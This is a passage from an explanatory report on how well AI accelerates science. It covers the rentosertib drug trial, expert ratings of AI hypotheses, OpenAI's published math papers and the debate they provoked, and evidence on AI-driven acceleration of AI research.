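The uncertainty is also large. Combining the published margins of error for the two groups gives a range for the difference of roughly −10 to +250 millilitres, which narrowly includes zero, so the drug could have had no benefit. The 119 millilitres is the result for the highest of three doses, and the more doses a trial includes, the more likely one of them is to do well by luck. If patients in a later trial varied as much as these did, it would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 119 millilitres, or about 170 in each group if the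 true difference were half that.

Insilico dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib on 9 September 2026, according to its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Until the results arrive, rentosertib is good evidence that AI can help design a drug people tolerate, but the evidence that the drug works is modest.

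### Success rates by phase

One drug cannot show whether AI improves the odds of success in clinical trials in general. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted the results up to 2023 for drugs and vaccines from companies built around AI. Of the 24 that had completed Phase 1, 21 succeeded, as did 4 of the 10 that had completed Phase 2.

For comparison, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, studied drug programmes of all kinds between 2011 and 2020. It found success rates of 52% in Phase 1, 28.9% in Phase 2 and 57.8% in Phase 3. Regulators approved 90.6% of the drugs that passed all three phases, so about 8% of drugs that entered trials reached patients.

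The Phase 1 result is very unlikely to be luck. If the true rate were 52%, the chance of 21 or more successes out of 24 would be less than 1 in 3,000. But the two groups of drugs may not be comparable. The AI group includes some repurposed drugs, which people were already known to tolerate, and some molecules aimed at targets that other companies had already explored. Young companies with few products may also be more eager to call a Phase 1 trial a success and move on.

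The Phase 2 result is much weaker evidence. If the true success rate were 28.9%, 4 or more of 10 programmes would succeed about a third of the time. The data fit any true rate from about 12% to 74%, a range that includes rates far worse and far better than 28.9%. Researchers would need about 140 completed Phase 2 programmes to reliably distinguish a true rate of 40% from one of 28.9%.

Phase 2 also matters more because it is where most drugs fail for lack of benefit. The next table combines the AI rates with historical rates for the later stages.

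| Assumption | Drugs approved, out of 100 entering Phase 1 | Phase 2 programmes per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| Historical rates throughout | 8 | 6.6 |
| AI rate in Phase 1 only | 13 | 6.6 |
| AI rates in Phases 1 and 2 | 18 | 4.8 |

A higher Phase 1 success rate would save companies some small, early trials, but they would still have to run as many Phase 2 programmes for each approved drug. Only a higher Phase 2 success rate would reduce that number, and the data do not yet show one.

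### Slow trials or better candidates?

Some people expect AI to change biology slowly because trials take so long. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) makes a similar argument about laboratories. It argues that agents have made ideas easy to produce, but cells need time to grow and robots can't speed that up. It also says the gap between proposing and validating ideas is widening in most fields. Since May, Google has been opening Co-Scientist to individual researchers, which will add to the backlog of untested ideas.

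Rentosertib's timetable supports this view. Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to having a candidate drug in early 2021. Approval in 2029 or 2030 would come roughly ten and a half years after the work began. Even if AI had done those 18 months of work in a day, patients would get the drug only 14% sooner. As Amdahl's law predicts, the trials limit the overall speedup, just as the code that AlphaEvolve left unchanged did.

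Others argue instead that AI can help most by choosing better drug candidates. Trials would take as long as before, but fewer would fail. If 16% of drugs succeeded instead of 8%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments. Fewer failures would also make it worthwhile to develop drugs for diseases that companies now avoid as too risky.

These views are compatible, since the length of trials determines when the benefits start and the success rate determines how large they are. For the next few years, the length of trials matters more. A drug designed by AI in December 2026 is unlikely to reach patients before the mid-2030s, however good it is, unless regulators allow shorter trials. Existing drugs such as vorinostat could arrive sooner because doctors already know much about their safety, but these drugs would still need trials to show that they work against the new disease.

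In the long term, better selection of targets and molecules could matter more than speed, but there is little evidence so far that AI improves it. The Phase 1 figures suggest that AI helps chemists make molecules that the body tolerates. Whether a drug works depends more on whether its target really drives the disease. Kosmos was least reliable on claims of that kind, and Co-Scientist has a handful of results in cells to support its own. Rentosertib is an unusually good test because AI chose its target as well as its structure. Success in Phase 3 would be one data point in favour of AI's choice of targets, but a more reliable estimate will require many more such drugs to finish Phase 2.

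## How scientists rate AI output, and what publication counts show

An expert can rate a hypothesis in minutes, but testing it may take years. A rating shows whether an idea seems new and plausible to someone who knows the field, which helps a laboratory decide what to test first. It can't show whether the idea works, because the expert doesn't know that before it is tested.

More novel ideas also tend to be less plausible. The idea that a common painkiller cures baldness would score higher for novelty, but lower for plausibility, than the idea that it relieves headaches in teenagers.

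### Authors rate AI hypotheses about their own work

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited scientists to judge AI hypotheses about questions they had studied, because a paper's authors usually know its question better than anyone else. The invitations covered 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them. Of these, 68% were in biology, 20% were in medicine, and the rest were in social science and chemistry.

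A language model first extracted each paper's central puzzle, background and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers then gave 26 models only the puzzle and background and asked for hypotheses. Each author scored the five most distinct hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue them.

In all, 6,749 scientists took part, or about one for every 18 preprints. Bao and colleagues discarded careless responses, which left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people. The people who replied worked on much the same topics as those who didn't, but they may have differed in their attitudes to AI.

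Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on how probable they thought it was as on how novel or feasible they thought it was (coefficients of 0.31, 0.12 and 0.13). They also preferred AI hypotheses that resembled their own, rating these as more probable but less novel. Willingness also depended partly on who was doing the rating. The most cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the AI hypotheses, although they rated them as no less novel, feasible or probable than other scientists did.

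The models rarely proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent (for example, that a popular supplement does not improve memory). Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the papers where the authors had proposed one, no model did. Some authors may have seen early data that suggested no effect, and the models did not have that data. But the gap remained when the researchers gave the models more of the paper or let them search the web.

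The survey can't show whether AI hypotheses are better or worse than human ones, because the authors scored only the AI hypotheses and knew that AI had written them. The models also had one attempt each, whereas a system such as Co-Scientist criticises and revises its ideas over many rounds.

### AI judges and automatic measures of novelty

Expert ratings are slow to collect, so many developers use AI models to rate ideas instead. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and rating scale as the human authors. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts' ratings on any quality, where 1 is perfect agreement. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% (0.35²) of the variation in the experts' scores.

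The AI judges' main problem was that they scored almost everything a little above the middle, while experts marked weak ideas harshly. Two of the judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (7.30 to 6.20 and 6.67 to 4.36). The experts weren't asked to make that comparison, so their ratings neither support nor contradict it. Still, a developer who uses one AI model to grade another should expect inflated scores.

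Other automatic measures look for unusual sequences of words, or for text that differs in meaning from earlier text. The researchers tested these measures and the AI judges on pairs of hypotheses that one scientist had rated differently for novelty. All of them picked the more novel hypothesis about half the time, as expected by chance. AI judges did somewhat better when they compared the two hypotheses directly, picking correctly 53% to 61% of the time, but their answers changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

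Experts don't agree much with one another. Across 26,731 conference submissions, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the survey ratings matched biologists' judgements of novelty in 69% of new pairs. The two figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that the model is a better judge than a reviewer. The model also learned from what scientists like now, so it might underrate an idea whose value they don't yet recognise.

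The AI judges were 2025 models, and the best models of late 2026 may match experts more closely. But even an AI judge that matched experts perfectly would only predict their opinions.

### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Two experiments on research about language models show how misleading those opinions can be. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers to write down research ideas. Another 79 reviewed these alongside ideas from an AI system, without knowing which were which. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The reviewers thought the AI ideas slightly less feasible.

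For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from both groups. Each received an idea at random, worked on it for more than 100 hours and wrote a four-page paper about the results. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of these measures.

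A short proposal can leave out almost everything that makes research difficult. It may compare a method with a weak baseline or assume an effect that doesn't exist, and reviewers often notice only when they see the experiments. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random, so researchers' skill probably doesn't explain the difference. But the study covered only 43 projects, all in one area of computer science, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model.

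In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed work up to June 2026 and still found that AI ideas often get worse once someone implements them. Bao and colleagues' survey stops at the stage where AI ideas looked best in Si and colleagues' experiments, so its ratings probably overstate how well the ideas would do in practice.

### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

If AI proposes hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, the backlog of untested hypotheses will grow, but that doesn't mean research has slowed. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test 8, and with AI it thinks of 20 and tests 10. It now tests a quarter more hypotheses, but its backlog grows by 10 a month instead of 2. The extra hypotheses are useful only if they help the laboratory choose better hypotheses to test.

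Mathematicians have to understand their results, even though they don't have to wait for cells to grow. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates being about 50% more productive with AI, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. Amdahl's law applies here too, since the parts of the work that AI is still bad at limit the overall speedup.

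### More papers, more citations and fewer topics

Publication counts are even easier to collect than ratings, but AI has made papers very cheap to produce, so more papers need not mean more discoveries. Kong and colleagues describe one system that writes a complete research paper for about $15 and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

Unlike publication counts, citations show that other researchers noticed a paper, but unreliable papers can be cited too. Researchers cited the materials study that MIT later disowned, for example.

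*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

These figures don't show that AI made anyone three times as productive. Ambitious scientists with large teams and plenty of data may be more likely to take up AI, and they would have published more than others even without it. The study also covers several decades, so much of the AI in it is older machine learning rather than chatbots or agents.

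AI use was also associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics across science, and with 22% less engagement between scientists who built on the same work. One likely reason is that AI works best where data is plentiful, so scientists who use it concentrate on the same subjects. Individual scientists can therefore benefit from AI even as science as a whole studies a narrower range of topics.

Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine. They checked the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science for statements that something had no effect. The share of abstracts with such a statement had been rising for years, but it fell after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and it fell faster in medicine, where scientists use AI more. The range of medical topics also narrowed. This timing fits the survey's finding that AI models avoid null hypotheses, but it doesn't prove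 that AI caused the change. James Evans co-wrote both studies, and they share some methods, so they are not fully independent.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups. By 25 November the collection had grown to 730 papers in 375 groups, and about 42% of the main results had formal proofs, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng.

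OpenAI had been less open about its failures two months earlier. In August it published "a selection of ten results" (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, 2026). The company said each cost under $2,000, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

If each of the 372 groups answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. This estimate is rough because a group may cover several problems, and some papers report progress rather than a full solution. The rate also depends on how hard the problems were. It is not comparable with the 3% that GPT-6 Astra scored on Erdős problems, because that test used different problems and a fixed budget.

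According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The three-hour average excludes failed attempts. If those took just as long, the model used about 12,000 hours in all, or 32 hours for each group of results, which is still less than a working week.

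The number of papers is a poor measure of their quality, and OpenAI itself describes them as "raw research data", not finished articles. Specialists' reactions are more informative. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, lists five results on percolation, the study of how connected paths form in random networks. He had tried hard to solve these problems in the 1990s and early 2000s and failed. His failed attempts are good evidence that the problems were difficult and important to the field before any AI system solved them. His remark that each of the 722 papers solves a famous problem is overstated, since the papers are grouped and many groups contain several.

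One of the papers proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that a human who had done this would have won "an instant Fields Medal". Mark Braverman (2026) mentions in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that within two months AI had also proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes the full Riemann hypothesis. The weaker result was still just as impressive, but it was much less useful once the stronger one had been proved.

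Mathematicians will need a long time to read the collection. First Proof assigned two or three referees to each AI submission. Doing the same for 730 papers would take 1,460 to 2,190 reports. Braverman, of Princeton University, estimates that the United States has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians, so about one in four or five of them would have to write a report. Formal proofs remove the need to check whether a result is correct, but someone still has to work out which results are worth learning.

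### What is a solved problem worth?

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, so mathematicians can debate the proof's value without first having to agree that it is true. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Terence Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they think AI companies harm mathematics by treating those problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

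They argue that a famous problem used to mark a place where existing methods failed, so anyone who solved it had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. A company that rushes out one solution after another can skip all of this, so a solved problem is now a weaker sign that anyone understands more than before.

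In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example of what people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about age 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the gaps between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which each differ by 6. He found that taking differences repeatedly leads to a constant for any power, and that for nth powers the constant is 1 × 2 × … × n. He never proved the theorem, but he later understood this part of mathematics much better because he had discovered it for himself.

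Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, still didn't sign. He thinks some mathematicians seek understanding because it helps them solve problems, while others solve problems because it helps them understand. He feels he partly belongs to the first group and did not want to tell them that their attitude is wrong. He has had early access to OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him.

Other critics point out that mathematicians rewarded output long before AI. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he says it would be strange for universities to count papers for decades and then blame machines for producing them efficiently. In *Slow Maths* (2026), Isabelle Gallagher, head of the French Mathematical Society, admits that her profession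 made heroes of people for their technical skill and how much they published, and she compares the use of AI to doping.

The opposing view is that an open problem belongs to nobody, so anyone may solve it by any means. OpenAI acts on this view. An advisory group of mathematicians that it helped set up asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI declined, saying it needed such tests to develop tools for science.

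Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends this side in the same pair of responses. He notes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He argues that people can study an AI proof afterwards, just as they study each other's. He also thinks that finding out a celebrated problem is easy for a machine is itself a discovery.

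Nguyen seems right that a correct proof adds something even if nobody understands it yet, since other people can build on it. Theorists built on the algorithms for 3SUM and matrix multiplication within weeks. But the medallists are right that a count of solved problems no longer measures understanding well. A better measure would be how many mathematicians use the ideas in a proof, which will take years to find out.

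Braverman thinks that people must decide what matters in mathematics and should feel free to change their minds. If at noon someone invented a way to make gold, and by dinner the price had collapsed, he writes, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts. He thinks that when proofs become easy to produce, their worth similarly changes, and that the mathematical community should take responsibility for setting the new value.

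In *Mathematicians*, Michael Freedman (2026) advises colleagues that if an AI system solves a problem on its own, the problem "was not hard enough". This standard makes sense for deciding which mathematics to reward, but it makes AI progress hard to measure, because no AI system could ever count as solving a hard problem alone, however good it became. Forecasters need ratings that mathematicians gave before the solution appeared. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems with such ratings, in several tiers of significance that draw on mathematicians' opinions.

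## Measured effects on AI research itself

A better way to train AI models is more directly relevant to takeoff speed than a new theorem, material or drug, because the company that owns it can use the savings to train a stronger model or run more experiments, and either may lead to further improvements. Some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR's summary of a pilot study. Whether that happens depends on how large the gains are and how quickly one leads to the next.

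### What a 1% saving is worth

AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time gives a sense of scale. Training gets cheaper every year anyway, as people find better methods, so the saving can be expressed as days of ordinary progress. Suppose training efficiency triples each year, which means that a company needs only a third as much computation to reach the same performance. Ordinary progress then delivers a 1% saving in

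365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln 3 ≈ 3.3 days.

A company would need about 109 separate savings of 1% to match one year of such progress.

The result depends on the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of about 3, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4. More recently, Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentioned rumours of a factor of 10.

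| Efficiency gain per year | Who gives it | Ordinary progress equal to a 1% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | Epoch AI | 3.5 days |
| 3 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.3 days |
| 4 times | Amodei | 2.6 days |
| 10 times | Rumours that Davidson mentions | 1.6 days |

The best-supported estimate is a factor of about 3, but it describes progress up to 2025, and OpenAI's recent data suggest that the rate may have risen. A 1% saving equals fewer days of progress when progress is faster.

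The saving could also speed up later research. If Google had 1% more computing power for experiments and nothing else changed, its research would go at most about 1% faster, adding at most 3.7 days of progress over a year. AlphaEvolve's kernel is evidence that AI can improve AI development, but a gain this small can't start a rapid feedback loop by itself.

### Tasks that agents finish alone

AI companies now also measure how much of their researchers' daily work AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often AI agents complete tasks the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March.

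The average hides large differences between types of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) focuses on this contrast. By Amdahl's law, the weaker skill limits the overall speed-up. If a researcher spends half the day on each type of work, and agents save all the time on tasks they complete and none on the rest, the work takes 48% as long, a speed-up of about 2.1 times. Perfect monitoring would increase that to only 2.7 times, while raising the success rate for serving code to 79% would increase it to 4.8 times.

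A success rate also depends on which tasks people assign. Suppose a researcher gives an agent 10 easy tasks and it completes 8. Later the researcher adds 10 hard tasks, and the agent completes 9 of the easy ones and 3 of the hard ones. The success rate falls from 80% to 60%, although the agent now completes 12 tasks instead of 8. The rate can also overstate improvement if researchers learn which tasks agents fail at and stop assigning them.

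An earlier OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (September 2026), covers January to July. It found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the figures exclude tasks it was uncertain about.

According to the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI cites technical support as an early success. Attendance dropped in 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help researchers with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

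Spending on agents has risen even faster than their success rate. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 a day by the November report, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. This shows that researchers rely on agents, but not that the results are worth the price, because researchers don't pay the bill.

### Time horizons

METR uses a fixed set of tasks, so its results don't depend on what researchers choose to delegate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

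To find it, METR pays people with relevant expertise to do each task and records how long the successful ones take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A simple curve of this type is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b determines how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

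The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work reliably. If b is 1, for example, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take humans 6.75 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks that take them about 16 minutes. It also doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, which may be far less than the human time.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months, or roughly threefold growth each year. The longest horizons on the two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable, but growth from 1 hour to 27 in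 20 months would mean doubling every 4.2 months on average.

Most of METR's tasks involve software and have answers that a program can check. Fewer research tasks are like this, because much of research is deciding what to try and interpreting unclear results. Even in software, code that passes automatic tests is not always useful, as METR's study with maintainers showed. But Kinniment and colleagues also report improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

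Longer horizons also cost more to measure. METR would have to pay for about 4,000 hours of skilled work to time three people on each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the same exercise will cost ten times as much a year later.

### Are researchers more productive?

Even a model with a long time horizon may not save people time, because they have to explain the task, wait and check the result. In 2025 METR tested this in a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

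That trial used tools from early 2025, so its 19% slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. METR then ran a second experiment with newer tools and reported early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though the margins of error included no effect in both groups. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This problem will probably get worse as AI improves, since the people who benefit most are the least willing to work without it.

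The lasting lesson of the 2025 trial is that people judge their own speed-up badly. This is one reason METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, gave little weight to Anthropic's survey of its own staff. The review also criticised the survey's sample size, question wording and answer options.

Companies can measure output by counting code instead of surveying engineers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. This doesn't mean they are eight times as productive, because agents may write longer code than people do, and engineers may now build things that weren't worth building before.

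In *Because 8 ≈ e²*, Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in code implies that AI has more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher achieves. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree. A reader's comment on the post shows that the rise means either that extra code can partly replace other work or that much of the code is not needed. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every result needed fixed amounts of coding and other work. If coding became instant, they could do twice as much of the other work, so they would need only twice as much code.

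Counting lines of code can't show which of the two explanations is right, so it can't show whether research has sped up. Research does go faster if a researcher uses the extra code to test many variants of an idea instead of thinking hard about which to try, but not if the extra code consists of dashboards that nobody reads.

A researcher who works twice as fast may not double the pace of research, which also depends on computing power. Anthropic's system card for Mythos, an earlier model, put the overall speed-up in research and development well below twofold.

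### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Another approach is to measure the models the research produces. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in the paper so that companies could agree on common safety limits.

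*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Loss would normally fall more slowly as computing power grows, because each further reduction takes a larger multiple of computing power than the one before.

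The loss might look like this if AI had made OpenAI's research seven times faster, but other causes could also explain it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points to a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in that time. On this account, the company solved its problems with large training runs, applied two years of ordinary human ideas, and used computing power that it could have used earlier.

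The timing supports gw's explanation for Spud itself. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI must have settled most of Spud's design by the end of 2025. The much better agents of mid-2026 cannot have helped with it. They may have contributed to the further fall in loss between Spud and GPT-6.2 five or six months later, but a loss curve doesn't show how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from more computing. OpenAI could help separate the two by publishing how much computation each model used.

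Some of the acceleration could also come from the way OpenAI measured it. The data cover 13 models, and only a few came out after the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. The text comes from OpenAI's own code, so if AI models wrote part of it, later models of the same family might predict it unusually well.

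Loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index.

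Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used downloadable models to estimate the size of this omission. Among models with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best downloadable models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, loss leaves out about half of their progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models too, but listed the omission of reinforcement learning as one drawback of using loss to set limits.

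### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and so includes the effects of reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speedup.

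The research speed-up from AI is the actual rate of progress divided by what the rate would have been without AI. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, the rate would have reached 1.4 without AI, so the speed-up is 2/1.4, or about 1.4. The speed-up is about 1.3 if AI accounts for half of the increase, and 2 only if it accounts for all of it.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that reinforcement learning, rather than help from AI agents, may have doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress in late 2025. OpenAI's progress on the same index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic may have had the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, which would explain why each company sped up once, by about the same factor, at different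 times.

METR saw internal evidence that might answer this objection, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say which relied on redacted material. Its assessment deserves more weight than a company's own claim, but less than a study whose data anyone can examine.

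The result also depends on which index is used. Epoch AI checked whether progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models and found that it did in three of its four measures. The fourth, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed steady progress. Epoch AI suggests that this is because companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind.

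### Faster ideas may wait for experiments

An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but running the experiment may occupy thousands of chips for days. If a company has ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips, most ideas will have to wait. This is the compute bottleneck argument, and it resembles the argument that slow clinical trials will limit AI's effect on medicine.

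OpenAI's experience in August suggests its researchers have experiments waiting for chips. When new security rules restricted experiments on its Astra models, the computing used for them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other experiments onto the freed chips and replaced about 85% of the lost work. OpenAI expects that computing may limit progress more as agents remove other obstacles.

How severe the bottleneck is depends on how well labour can replace computing. A simple economic model shows this. Let L be the amount of research labour, from people and AI together, and K the amount of computing power, with both equal to 1 today. If they matter equally at the start, research output is

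R = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is 0, every unit of labour needs a fixed amount of computing, so extra labour alone does not raise output. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(L·K). The table shows the factor by which research output rises if labour grows and computing power does not.

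| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

If the number of chips is fixed, adding AI labour can raise research output without limit when the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1 or above, but only up to a limit when it is below 1.

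In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of the model. σ was 2.58 when they counted a company's total research computing, which means labour could easily replace computing, but −0.10, effectively zero, when they counted how many experiments the company had enough computing to run at the scale of its largest models.

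The two versions differ because the largest models have grown so quickly. If a company gets ten times as many chips but its largest training run also grows tenfold, it can run only as many full-scale experiments as before. The higher estimate is closer to the truth if researchers can learn most of what they need from small models. The data cover too few companies and years to show whether the higher or lower estimate is better.

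Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also writing in 2025, think rapid feedback is plausible even with a fixed number of chips. Better researchers can get more from each experiment, for example by choosing more promising ideas, catching bugs before a run starts and stopping failing runs early. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments, as long as the experiments don't have to get larger.

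According to Mowshowitz, METR reported no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is weak evidence against a later bottleneck, because the table's rows differ little when labour has grown only a few times. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agent's day were worth a person's, labour would have grown by a factor of about 4.1, and research output by a factor of 1.6 with a σ of 0.5 or 2.3 with a σ of 2.58. The margin of error on METR's estimate for Anthropic runs from 1.3 to 3, which includes both figures, so measurements this imprecise can't distinguish a company near its ceiling from one that has no ceiling.

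### Whether the gains keep compounding

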